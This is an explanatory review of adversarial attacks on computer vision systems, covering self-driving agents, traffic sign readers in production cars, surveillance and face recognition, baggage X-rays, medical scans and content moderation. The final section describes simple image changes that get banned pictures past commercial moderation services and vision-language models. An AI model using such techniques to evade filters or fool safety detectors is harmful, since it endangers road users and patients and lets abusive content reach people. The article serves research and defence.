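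TCP and NEAT both have a rule that compares the planned path with the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent ignores the network and steers towards the GPS point. When the researchers switched this rule off in TCP, the same kind of patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without the rule. Wong and colleagues attribute this to its controller, the component that converts a planned path into steering commands. But when they replaced the network's planned direction with a constant left turn and switched the rule off, NEAT left its lane too. So the controller doesn't block every bad plan, and the patch's influence was probably too weak or too brief to steer NEAT off course. By their count, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

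The difference between stopping and steering makes sense, because a rule that checks direction against a route does not flag a car for slowing down, and a car that stops for no reason looks much like one that has stopped for an obstacle. An unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than a swerve into oncoming traffic, though it could cause a rear-end collision or leave a passenger stranded.

The study covers one straight road and one turn, and the researchers turned off realistic lighting on the patches to preserve their colours, which helps the attacker. The study is more useful for showing which parts of an agent block an attack than for estimating how often an attack would succeed.

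### Do end-to-end models remove the buffer?

Without a tracker or a route rule, errors in the network's output directly affect the steering. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) measured this effect on a small wheeled robot in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*. The robot's network uses an image of the track to predict a point to aim for, and a simple controller steers towards that point. They ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

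On the robot's steering scale, the average deviation was 0.02 in normal driving, 0.27 under the fast gradient sign method and 0.42 under PGD. The PGD figure is hard to interpret because the robot's own computer had to calculate the attack, which cut its frame rate by 68.5%, so some of the deviation may come from slow reactions. PGD also started from a random perturbation, and its ten small steps could cover only a tenth of the perturbation budget, so much of the final perturbation was random noise.

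Both attacks assume that the attacker has broken into the robot's software. Someone with that access could also overwrite the steering command directly, and doing so caused a larger deviation, 0.72. Projecting false lane lines onto the floor required no break-in or gradient and caused a deviation of 0.27, the same as the fast gradient sign method. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how often the robot left its lane or hit anything.

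OpenPilot, which drivers can install in ordinary cars, also relies on an end-to-end model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) digitally altered the car ahead in recorded driving videos and measured the model's estimate of its distance. When that car was less than 20 metres away, a version of PGD caused an average error of 34 metres, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise. Beyond 20 metres, the attack caused an error of about 8 metres. The model is evidently vulnerable, especially at short range, where an error leaves the least time to react. But these errors were measured in a single component on recorded video, where the car's response can't affect later frames.

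Their stop-sign test is less convincing. Random noise reduced the mAP of YOLOv8, a newer detector in the YOLO series, to 70.5, while the same version of PGD left it at 95.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attack has limited effect when a detector looks for only one class. The attack may also have been badly tuned, since it did less damage than noise.

The strongest evidence that end-to-end models lack a buffer comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*. They tried to lead a simulated car to the wrong destination while it went on driving normally, rather than make it crash. The attacker's car drives in front with a screen on its back and changes the displayed pattern according to how the victim steers. A fixed patch soon passes out of view, but the screen stays in view, and the attacker can adjust the pattern when it fails.

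They tested TCP and SimLingo, a newer agent that includes a language model, on 39 pairs of routes. Each agent ended up within a few metres of the attacker's destination on 34 of the pairs. Across both agents, the attack succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one intersection and 20 of 26 with three, since every extra intersection gives the victim another chance to return to its own route. On a further test route, the attack worked in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. It failed in heavy rain, which blurred the pattern, and when a low sun reflected off the attacker's car.

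TCP had resisted every steering patch in the CARLA leaderboard study. The new attack probably succeeded partly because its pattern was constantly adjusted. The aims also differed, because following another car through a junction requires a less unusual path than crossing into the opposing lane. Sun's team also used a different version of TCP, and describe its controller but not the GPS rule that had protected it before. An inactive rule would easily explain the different results, but if the rule was active, the new attack got past it.

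The tests on the 39 routes also lacked an important control, a lead car with a blank screen. Driving models learn from traffic, where it is often right to follow the car ahead, so the victim might sometimes have taken the wrong turn without any pattern. Sun and colleagues did compare driving with and without a pattern indoors, using a model car set to drive straight ahead and a phone as the screen. The car's average steering angle was 1.4° with no pattern, 20.5° to the left with one pattern and 13.1° to the right with another. The pattern can therefore steer a real camera-driven vehicle, but this test had no junctions and no planned route for the car to return to.

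End-to-end models seem to remove the protection that tracking gave the car at the stop sign. Any replacement depends on the checks that developers place after the network, and the checks in TCP and NEAT are far better at keeping the car on its route than at preventing a needless stop. Researchers could measure how much protection such a check provides by running the moving-screen attack on one version of TCP with the GPS rule on and off, using both a patterned and a blank screen in each case.

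## Traffic sign attacks tested on commercial cars

Researchers can't inspect the network in a production car's sign reader or switch off one of the reader's checks, as they did with the simulated driving agents. They often see only what appears on the dashboard. But a test on a production car includes whatever protection the manufacturer has built in.

### One car on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, an electronics supplier where they work on car security, reported what they believed was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. They used only speed limit signs, because most commercial systems recognised no others, and altered them so that the car would read a different limit. The changes were in shades of grey, so a person might take them for wear or sun damage.

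The team had no access to the car's software, so they computed the alterations on their own classifiers and relied on them to fool the car's system too. They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work, so they screened about 1,500 candidates against a second classifier and printed a few of those that fooled it most reliably. They then drove the car several laps around a closed track in the Negev desert, at 30 to 70 km/h and in changing light, and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal network.

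The car read some altered signs correctly, misread others as the speed limit the attackers had chosen, and ignored others. Sometimes the sign reader froze for about a minute, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They counted a freeze or a reading of the chosen wrong limit as a success, and an ignored sign as a failure. By that count, about 40% of the printed signs succeeded, and those signs worked on almost every lap.

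The 40% applies to signs that had passed a screening, so an unscreened sign would be less likely to fool the car. But an attacker could screen signs too. The test showed that an attack can transfer from a home-made classifier to a production system and work repeatedly, but it used only one unnamed car, so we can't infer from it how many other cars would misread the same signs.

Other early tests were also narrow. *MobilBye* (2019) used a drone to project false traffic signs in front of a moving car fitted with an add-on unit from Mobileye, a major supplier of driver-assistance cameras. CybersecAsia describes tests on two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras, in which stickers on speed limit signs caused misreadings almost immediately.

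### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), most of whom had also worked on the stop-sign simulations, tested four cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the 15 best sellers in the United States. The paper keeps them anonymous but says they are four of these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 reads only stop signs, car 2 reads both stop signs and speed limit signs, and cars 3 and 4 read only speed limit signs, for a total of five sign-reading functions.

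The researchers chose SIB, FTE and the 2018 stickers from Eykholt's team, the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests. All three had failed to make the simulated car cross the stop line. The researchers rebuilt each attack and computed it on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six versions. With five functions to attack, there were 30 combinations.

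Each car approached the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, three times per combination. A run counted as a success for the attack if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or when passing a 25 mph sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The table shows the number of successful runs out of three and the transfer rate that each attack's original paper reported.

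| Attack and public detector | Original transfer rate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, 25 mph | Car 3, 25 mph | Car 4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers, YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 stickers, Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB, YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
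| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty-eight combinations failed every time and two succeeded every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates didn't predict which attack would work. The 2018 stickers had the lowest published rate but fooled car 2. FTE had the highest, and its designers had reported fooling one commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here.

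The 6.67% is an average over attacks, but an attacker can choose the one that works best. Someone who could try all six versions on car 2 would find two that hide a stop sign from it. Counting a function as vulnerable if any version worked, one of the five was vulnerable. The individual results are also uncertain, because each combination was run only three times. At the 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be as high as 63% for a combination that failed all three times, and as low as 37% for one that succeeded all three times.

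Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, although the team tested one model from each of only four. If the untested brand was Toyota, the share drops to about 19%, and even that assumes that every model of a brand uses the same system.

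### Signs the car remembers

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute before driving past the place where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as though the sign were still there. The display showed a speed limit as the car passed the spot, and kept showing a stop sign until the car passed it. An ordinary tracker, like the one in the simulations, drops an object within about three seconds. These cars evidently store a sign together with its location and delete it only after passing it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

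Such a memory makes a sign harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car has five opportunities to detect and store a sign as it approaches, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each. Hiding a real sign requires the attack to work all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. Faking a sign requires it to work at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. Averaging over video frames, the usual way of scoring attacks, would give 50% for both.

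Like the stop-sign simulation, the example assumes that the attack's success at one moment is independent of its success at the others. If the attack instead worked at all five moments on half the approaches and at none on the other half, hiding and faking would both succeed 50% of the time. Real approaches probably fall between these two cases.

Memory can't fully explain the failures. All six attacks on car 1 failed even though it didn't appear to remember signs, and the only car that any attack fooled does remember them. The study may have counted an attack on car 1 as a failure if the stop sign appeared even once on the car's display, which would have much the same effect as a memory. But the simplest explanation for many of the failures may be that the patterns transferred poorly to the cars' networks.

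### Scoring attacks on the whole system

Few research groups can borrow four new cars, so Wang and colleagues devised two scores that estimate the effect of sign memory from tests on public detectors. They divide the approach into n stretches and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each. The score for hiding, SysHA, and the score for faking, SysAA, are

SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(d / nvt) and SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d / nvt)

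Π means the product over all the stretches, d is the distance from which the detector can normally read the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time the car needs to store a sign. The car covers vt metres in that time, so the approach contains d / (vt) moments, shared equally among the stretches. A car travelling at 12 metres per second that needs half a second to store a sign covers 6 metres per moment, so a 30-metre approach contains five moments, as in the example above.

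The table compares the usual average over frames with SysHA for stop signs. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors that weren't used to compute the attacks.

| Attack | Full access, average | Full access, SysHA | Transfer, average | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

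An attack's average success rate can mislead when its success depends on distance. With full access to the detector, FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres, but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car that remembers signs would almost certainly store this one at 15 to 20 metres, so hiding it at close range would make no difference.

Two of the attacks have higher average scores on unfamiliar detectors than on the one they were designed for, probably because a high score on a single detector can raise the average. For example, an attack that hides the sign completely from one detector in six and fails on the other five has a mean score of 17%. Tests on the commercial cars showed a similar pattern, with complete success on one function and none on the others.

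Faking a sign looks far easier than hiding one by these measures. SIB's faking attack makes a detector see a stop sign where there isn't one. With full access to the detector, SIB's hiding attack looked about three times as effective as its faking attack by the usual average, but the new scores are 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. On unfamiliar detectors, they are 12.4% and 64.2%. A refinement that raised another faking attack's average by 22 points raised its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, so it would add almost nothing against a car that remembers the signs it detects.

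The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest, because nobody outside the manufacturers knows t. The cars that remember signs stored them every time, even at the shortest display the researchers tried, one second, so t is at most one second. The researchers averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time at every distance, and a car approaches from 30 metres at 30 mph. If t is one second, the approach has about two moments and the attack hides the sign 79% of the time. If t is 0.05 seconds, it has about 45 moments and the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time.

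The same formula suggests that the rooftop test was unusually hard for the attacker. Wang and colleagues kept to 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof, and at that speed the car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres. With t at one second, the 90% attack would succeed on 24% of approaches at 5 mph, against 79% at 30 mph. Some of the 28 failures might therefore have succeeded at road speed, and the two patterns that hid a stop sign from car 2 throughout a slow approach look more serious.

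The attacker in these tests also had no access to the cars' software and didn't adjust the patterns after seeing the results. A car's owner could adjust them by watching the dashboard. Judging by the scores, faking a sign should be more dangerous than hiding one, but the researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars.

### Fake signs on two production cars

Two members of the same team helped test that prediction a year later. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but most people don't. The attack, DiffSign, combines a detector's loss with a measure of how well the picture fits a written description, such as one with a ghost in place of the word "STOP".

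The researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past the printed pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each arrangement, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side. After each run, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The pictures were meant to make the cars detect a 5 km/h speed limit or, on one of the cars, a "children crossing" warning. The false sign appeared on the dashboard or central display in 97% of runs.

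This fits the prediction, but both the attack and the test differ from the rooftop study, so the results don't directly compare faking with hiding. The car tests also had no control picture with the same shape and colours but no adversarial optimisation. In digital tests on YOLO v5, success at faking a speed limit sign fell to 0.3% when the researchers removed the detector's loss, so the optimisation clearly matters for that model, but it is unknown whether it matters as much for the two cars.

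An attacker could make a car display a false speed limit by printing an ordinary speed limit sign, but other people may not notice a DiffSign attack. Among 121 participants, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many would probably find it odd. In a related test, people relied mainly on the word "STOP", while the detector relied more on shape and colour. Ma and colleagues suggest training sign-recognition systems to pay more attention to text. They acknowledge that the two commercial systems and two types of sign they tested may not represent the rest of the market.

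### The infrared attack

Drivers or road crews may spot stickers and posters. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) avoided this by using infrared laser light, which people can't see but many camera sensors can detect. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) presented a cheaper version without a laser. According to the paper, earlier infrared attacks could make a classifier misread a sign, but this one also lets the attacker choose which wrong label the classifier gives, such as a speed limit for a stop sign.

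The researchers tested open-source classifiers and detectors, including YOLO v8 and Faster R-CNN, on images from their own cameras, but didn't test any commercial sign reader. For the driving tests, they mounted a camera at a car's rear-view mirror, drove past the sign at 10 and 30 km/h, and ran the models on the video. At 30 km/h, the attack made the models classify a speed limit sign as a lower limit in 98.0% of frames, classify a stop sign as a speed limit in 84.5%, and miss a sign completely in 85.7%.

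These figures are averages over frames, the kind of measure that Wang and colleagues criticise. If an attack works 85.7% of the time at each of five independent moments, it hides the sign on only 46% of approaches from a car that stores detected signs in memory. Attacks that change one sign into another are harder to assess because the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory, which nobody has tested.

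Daylight limits the attack much more. The physical tests used up to about 1,100 lux, while Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on their rooftop and Ma and colleagues about 7,000 on a cloudy day. In digital tests on German signs, the attack's success at getting a speed limit sign misread as the lowest limit fell from 96% at 10 lux to 5% at 5,000 lux. The evidence so far suggests the attack is a threat at dusk, at night or in deep shade. It also requires a camera without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues say many car cameras lack one because filters make it harder for them to see in low light.

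### From the dashboard to the brakes

In the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, a successful attack changed only what the car displayed. If sign reading controls nothing else, the main danger is to a driver who relies on the display, since one who looks at the road still sees the stop sign, or sees that there is no 5 km/h limit. Other driver-assistance systems sound an alert, and a false alert may distract the driver or lead them to ignore later ones.

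The consequences are greater when the car itself acts on the sign, and Wang and colleagues give Tesla as an example of a system that tries to do so. The clearest case of a misread sign affecting a production car's speed comes from the tests on the 2016 Teslas by the security company McAfee. It reported in 2020 that a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign made the camera read 85, and that when the driver switched on a cruise control that took its speed from the sign, the car began to accelerate and the driver had to brake.

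For stop signs, the evidence that a car physically responds comes from simulation. DiffSign made a simulated car stop unnecessarily in ten runs out of ten, while SIB's fake stop sign never did, because the detector recognised it only at short range. SysAA still gives SIB's fake sign a high score, because a single detection is enough to put it on the display, even if it comes too late for the car to brake. Zimmer and colleagues argue that a car will probably brake if it detects a 20 km/h sign where its map lists a limit of 80, but they didn't test this.

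The manufacturers have said little in public. Mobileye responded to the tape test by saying that a person could also have misread the altered sign. Wang and colleagues told all four carmakers their results and agreed not to name the cars, so owners of the five candidate models can't tell whether theirs is the one that misses stickered stop signs. Ma and colleagues also withheld the brands. Zimmer and colleagues notified Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi, but their paper doesn't include any replies. None of the three papers reports that a manufacturer has fixed the problem, or cites a malicious use of such a sign on a public road.

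## Security uses beyond the road: faces, baggage, medical scans, image filters and reconnaissance

It is easier to see who would profit from an error in other uses of computer vision than to name anyone who would profit from a misread road sign. A burglar gains if a security camera misses him, a clinic if software approves an unnecessary operation, and a spammer if a filter passes a banned picture.

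| Use | Vision task | Who gains from an error | Does a person check? | Attacks outside research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security cameras | Detecting people | Intruders | A guard, if one is watching | None reported |
| Face recognition | Classifying or matching faces | Impostors, people avoiding recognition | Sometimes | None reported |
| Baggage screening | Detecting prohibited items | Smugglers | Yes, a screener sees the X-ray | None reported |
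| Medical scans | Classification, segmentation | Clinics, insurers, drug companies | Usually a doctor | None found by 2019, but cruder billing fraud is common |
| Content moderation | Classification | People who post banned images | For some images | Yes, every day |
| Ad blocking | Detecting ads | Advertisers and publishers | The user sees the ad | Yes, mainly through disguised page code |
| Phishing detection | Classifying web pages | Fraudsters | The intended victim | Yes |
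| Reconnaissance and targeting | Detection, image matching | The owner of the target | Analysts for satellite images, perhaps nobody for a missile | Tyres on aircraft, purpose unconfirmed |

"None reported" refers to the main experiments on each use. The lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because a successful attack may go unnoticed.

### Patches that hide a person

An automated security camera can run a person detector and raise an alarm when it finds someone. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 centimetres wide to hide whoever carries it from the detector YOLO v2. Stop signs all look alike, but people differ in build, clothing and pose, so the researchers optimised a single pattern over many photographs of pedestrians. They minimised a loss with three parts:

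L = L_obj + α · L_nps + β · L_tv

The first part is the highest objectness score of any box in the image. The second penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and the third penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights α and β set how much the two penalties count.

With the patch added digitally to test photographs, YOLO v2 detected 26.5% of the people it had found in the unaltered versions. With a patch of random noise, it detected 87.1% of them, so most of the effect comes from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body. With a patch designed to lower the score for the class "person" instead of the objectness score, it detected 77.6% of them. Patches of that type tended to make the detector report a different object, and one designed to lower both scores ended up looking like a teddy bear.

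There is less evidence that the printed patch works. Thys and colleagues filmed people carrying it and judged from the video that it worked "quite well", but gave no success rate. The patch had to be held in the right position, and it didn't transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Other researchers have since put patches on clothing, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023).

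An intruder also has to stay hidden for more than one frame. If a detector finds someone in 26.5% of frames and the frames are independent, it has a 95% chance of finding them at least once in ten frames. A camera that raises an alarm after one detection would usually catch the intruder, while one that requires several detections in a row might not. But the 26.5% comes from photographs of different people, so it doesn't show whether a particular person would stay hidden from one frame to the next.

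Patches can also fool newer networks. The 2025 tests in *Vision Transformers* used four transformer classifiers that decide whether a cropped picture shows a person. With a patch in the picture, they missed between 40.0% and 99.97% of the people. The network that missed 40.0% was trained on a much larger labelled dataset than an otherwise similar network that missed 66.4%. The researchers conclude that broader pretraining helps, but they compared only one such pair.

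Those figures probably overstate the threat. The patches filled 30% to 60% of the image, and the researchers did not test plain patches of the same size for comparison, so some of the misses may have occurred because the patch covered the person. The success rate also counts people whom the classifier would have missed anyway. The DINOv3 version missed 65.2% of people with the patch, but it missed 31.4% in one of the tests without patches. The paper describes the results as transfer from older convolutional networks to transformers, but it was the method that transferred, since the researchers optimised a patch for each transformer. They tested everything digitally and left printed patches to future work.

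Neither study tested a commercial surveillance system. A guard watching the video would see a person carrying a brightly patterned board, so the attack makes most sense where nobody watches until the software raises an alarm.

### Patterned glasses

Thys and colleagues took their two printing penalties from a 2016 attack on face recognition, in which researchers printed patterned fronts for spectacle frames and wore them in front of a camera. They aimed either to stop the network from recognising the wearer (dodging) or to make it identify the wearer as a particular other person (impersonation).

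Three of the researchers tried both goals against two networks to which they had full access, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of photographs, although one person needed larger frames to dodge the smaller network. Impersonation was much less reliable. Two of the six attempts worked in every photograph, two in about 88% and two in only about 16%.

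Real access systems normally reject low-confidence matches, so the researchers set a minimum confidence of 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger one. The smaller network's threshold accepted 92% of genuine users and no impostors who weren't wearing adversarial glasses. The two impersonations that had always succeeded still did, the two that had succeeded 88% of the time fell to 75% and 48%, and the two that had succeeded 16% of the time fell to zero. Success evidently depends a great deal on who is impersonating whom.

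The conditions were easy for the attacker. The three wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression. The researchers also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service that they could only query. All four impersonations succeeded, but the researchers had trained the service on just ten people and edited the glasses into digital photographs. Randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge recognition by the service, without impersonating anyone, in several images. Someone trying to avoid recognition may therefore not need a computed pattern, and can often cover their face instead.

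*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) shows that small changes to an uploaded photograph can make commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images, identify a public figure as whomever the attacker chooses. Someone could use this to get a chatbot to confirm a false claim about a picture. The result doesn't show that a person could get through an airport gate under another name, because the attacker edited the photograph after it was taken.

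### Baggage X-rays

Baggage scanners at airports and railway stations may use a detector to help operators find weapons. Printed patterns are useless against these scanners because an X-ray image depends on an object's material and thickness and loses most of its surface colour and texture. *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead computed the shapes of small objects that would disrupt detection when placed near a prohibited item in the same bag.

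The researchers made the objects, packed them with ordinary belongings and took 80 images with a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports. They ran their own detectors on those images. The table gives mAP for two of the detectors, one of which, DOAM, is designed for X-rays.

| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial objects | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| Best arrangement found | 33.2 | 24.7 |
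| Same arrangement, slightly disturbed | 51.0 | 57.4 |
| Random arrangement | 76.2 | 75.6 |

The objects therefore have a substantial effect outside a simulation, but much of it depends on how they lie in the bag, and they can move when the bag is tipped. An attacker who couldn't control their position would have only one attempt, with a result somewhere between those in the last two rows.

mAP is also a poor measure of how many knives would get through. The physical test had four classes, scissors and three types of knife. If the detector labels a folding knife as a utility knife, the score falls, but the operator still opens the bag. False alarms lower the score as well, and they make a search more likely. In digital tests, Liu and colleagues compared their main attack, which aimed for any wrong label, with one that tried to make items disappear. The second left a higher mAP, 38.8 against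 23.1, yet it caused more missed items, 1,632 against 1,274. The version that looks weaker by the usual score is the one that a smuggler would prefer.

Liu and colleagues couldn't test the scanner's own detection software, which the manufacturer keeps secret. They also required that the objects not cover the prohibited item, so a screener who examines the image could still spot it. The risk would grow if screeners came to look only at bags the software had flagged.

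### Medical scans and billing fraud

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked three classifiers modelled on leading medical systems of the time. One detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. Each gave one of two answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

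| Images given to the classifier | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, full access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transferred from another network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image of the other class | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The transferred attacks did unusually well compared with those on ordinary photographs, partly because the substitute network had the same architecture as the target, a ResNet-50. Finlayson and colleagues argue that a real attacker could often match the target's architecture, because most published medical systems start from one of a few standard networks. There were also only two classes, so any error gave the attacker the wrong answer they wanted.

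*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up article in *Science*, describes a financial motive for attacking medical classifiers. American insurers decide whether to pay for treatment, and clinics earn more when they do. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if its own classifier labels the photograph as melanoma. A dishonest clinic might first submit a photograph of another patient's mole. Skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images can be as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could catch the swap by comparing each image with the patient's earlier ones. The clinic might then alter the right patient's photograph imperceptibly. If it did this only for borderline moles, on which doctors disagree anyway, a human reviewer would have little chance of proving fraud.

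An insurer could also alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment in a clinical trial. A doctor might even alter the input for a patient's benefit, for instance to get a painkiller prescription past software that scores the risk of addiction.

The argument's weak point is that someone who can alter a scan on a hospital's computers can often alter the written record too, and changing "benign" to "malignant" in a report requires no knowledge of neural networks. An intruder who wants to harm a patient therefore has little need for an adversarial example. This objection matters less in the billing case, where the clinic controls its own records and the insurer asks for the image because it doesn't trust them. An altered image lets the clinic get past that check.

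This kind of fraud requires insurers to use software that checks images. In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that many insurers were starting to ask for images and text as proof, but they presented the melanoma classifier as a hypothetical example. A review of current systems, *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence*, describes software that compares billing codes with the notes of a visit and looks for unusual charges. Someone trying to cheat that software would manipulate the codes rather than an image.

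Many health care providers already manipulate what they submit to insurers. The *Science* article reports that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, but that "upcoding", or billing for a more expensive service than the one provided, was rampant. It also describes a grey area, in which a medical society advised doctors treating obese patients to list the component conditions of metabolic syndrome instead of the code for the syndrome itself, because insurers tended to reject that code in combination with obesity. Every code on such a claim is true, but the choice of codes still changes the decision. A dermatologist could similarly photograph a mole from whichever angle gets the classifier to label it malignant.

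Finlayson and colleagues propose that the camera or scanner store a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, when it takes an image. An insurer could then tell whether anyone had changed the image afterwards. This would stop PGD, which needs to edit the file, but not a favourable camera angle or a patch attached to the lens, because those affect the image before the hash is made.

An attack on segmentation can be subtler than one on a yes-or-no diagnosis. Drug trials often use chest scans to measure how much tumour a patient has, and a model that outlines tumours could automate this. An attacker could distort the measurement by shifting a tumour's outline slightly. For a round tumour 20 millimetres across, moving the outline inwards by 1 millimetre all round would reduce the measured volume by 27%. The attacks on street scenes can change one object's outline and leave the rest of the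 segmentation map almost intact, and their formulas don't depend on what the picture shows. A medical segmentation model would probably be vulnerable too, especially if it used a frozen public backbone, although this is an inference from other kinds of images. A trial sponsor who wanted to alter the results this way would still need access to the scans before the model measured them.

*The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning* extends the insurance argument to lung scans, where someone might alter a healthy scan to support a claim. As with moles, the fraud works only if the insurer relies on software to read the image.

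### Content moderation: an attack in daily use

The evidence of real attackers is much better for image filters. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, most of them Google researchers, write in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) that people manipulate images to get past online platforms' filters "daily and at scale". The manipulations are usually obvious, because viewers tolerate them, as they do when they watch a pirated boxing match.

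The team built a test from 22 such changes, similar to those it had seen people use against Google's filters. The changes include overlaid patterns, altered colours and pictures blended into other pictures. The researchers applied them to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dogs and birds, and tuned each change so that a person could still classify at least 48 of 50 sample images. They kept three changes out of training and counted a model as right about an image only if it was right under all three, to imitate an attacker who tries several versions. A model that is right 80% of the time under each change would score 51% if its errors were independent.

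Larger models and those with more pretraining data did better. So did models trained on the other 19 changes, although each additional change helped less than the one before. Adversarial training against small perturbations, the main defence in the research literature, did not help against the changes that real attackers were making. It isn't designed for them, since an overlaid pattern far exceeds any perturbation budget that it uses.

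Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested whether newer commercial services had solved the problem. They ran 1,000 pornographic images through the moderation services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI, then altered the images each service flagged. The alterations required no gradients, substitute model or knowledge of the service. The table shows the share of these altered images that each service passed as safe.

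| Change to the image | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Inverted colours | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Random black and white specks | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

The researchers added as many specks as they could while keeping a standard similarity score at 0.6 or more, where 1 means identical. Without that limit, 99.6% of the flagged images got past OpenAI's service at some level of specks, but heavy noise can ruin a picture for its intended audience too.

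OpenAI's service passed 88 of the 1,000 images unaltered, and inverting the colours got 74 more through. A person with many banned pictures would do about as well by posting them all unaltered and seeing which survive. Amazon's 44% is more serious, because it shows that one fixed change can defeat a service that had caught 96% of the originals.

OpenAI's service did worse on other material. Inverting the colours got 34.7% of flagged images past it in a mixed set of sexual, violent and self-harm content, and 21.5% in a set of memes. Before the change, it had flagged only 23.4% and 11.5% of those sets, so many of the flagged images may have been borderline cases that a small change could get past it. Averaged over all the changes, self-harm images got through most often. Alecci and colleagues conclude that a platform shouldn't rely on a single such service, and should send uncertain cases to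 further checks or human reviewers.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (November 2026) describes a more sophisticated and more effective method, which exploits a difference between the picture that a service analyses and the one that a viewer sees. Six commercial moderation services caught every explicit image in the control group but none of the camouflaged ones. Nine vision-language models failed in the same way, though eight of them had caught images camouflaged by an earlier method. To fix this, the service has to analyse the picture that viewers will see. Making the classifier more robust would not help, because it is already right about the picture it receives.

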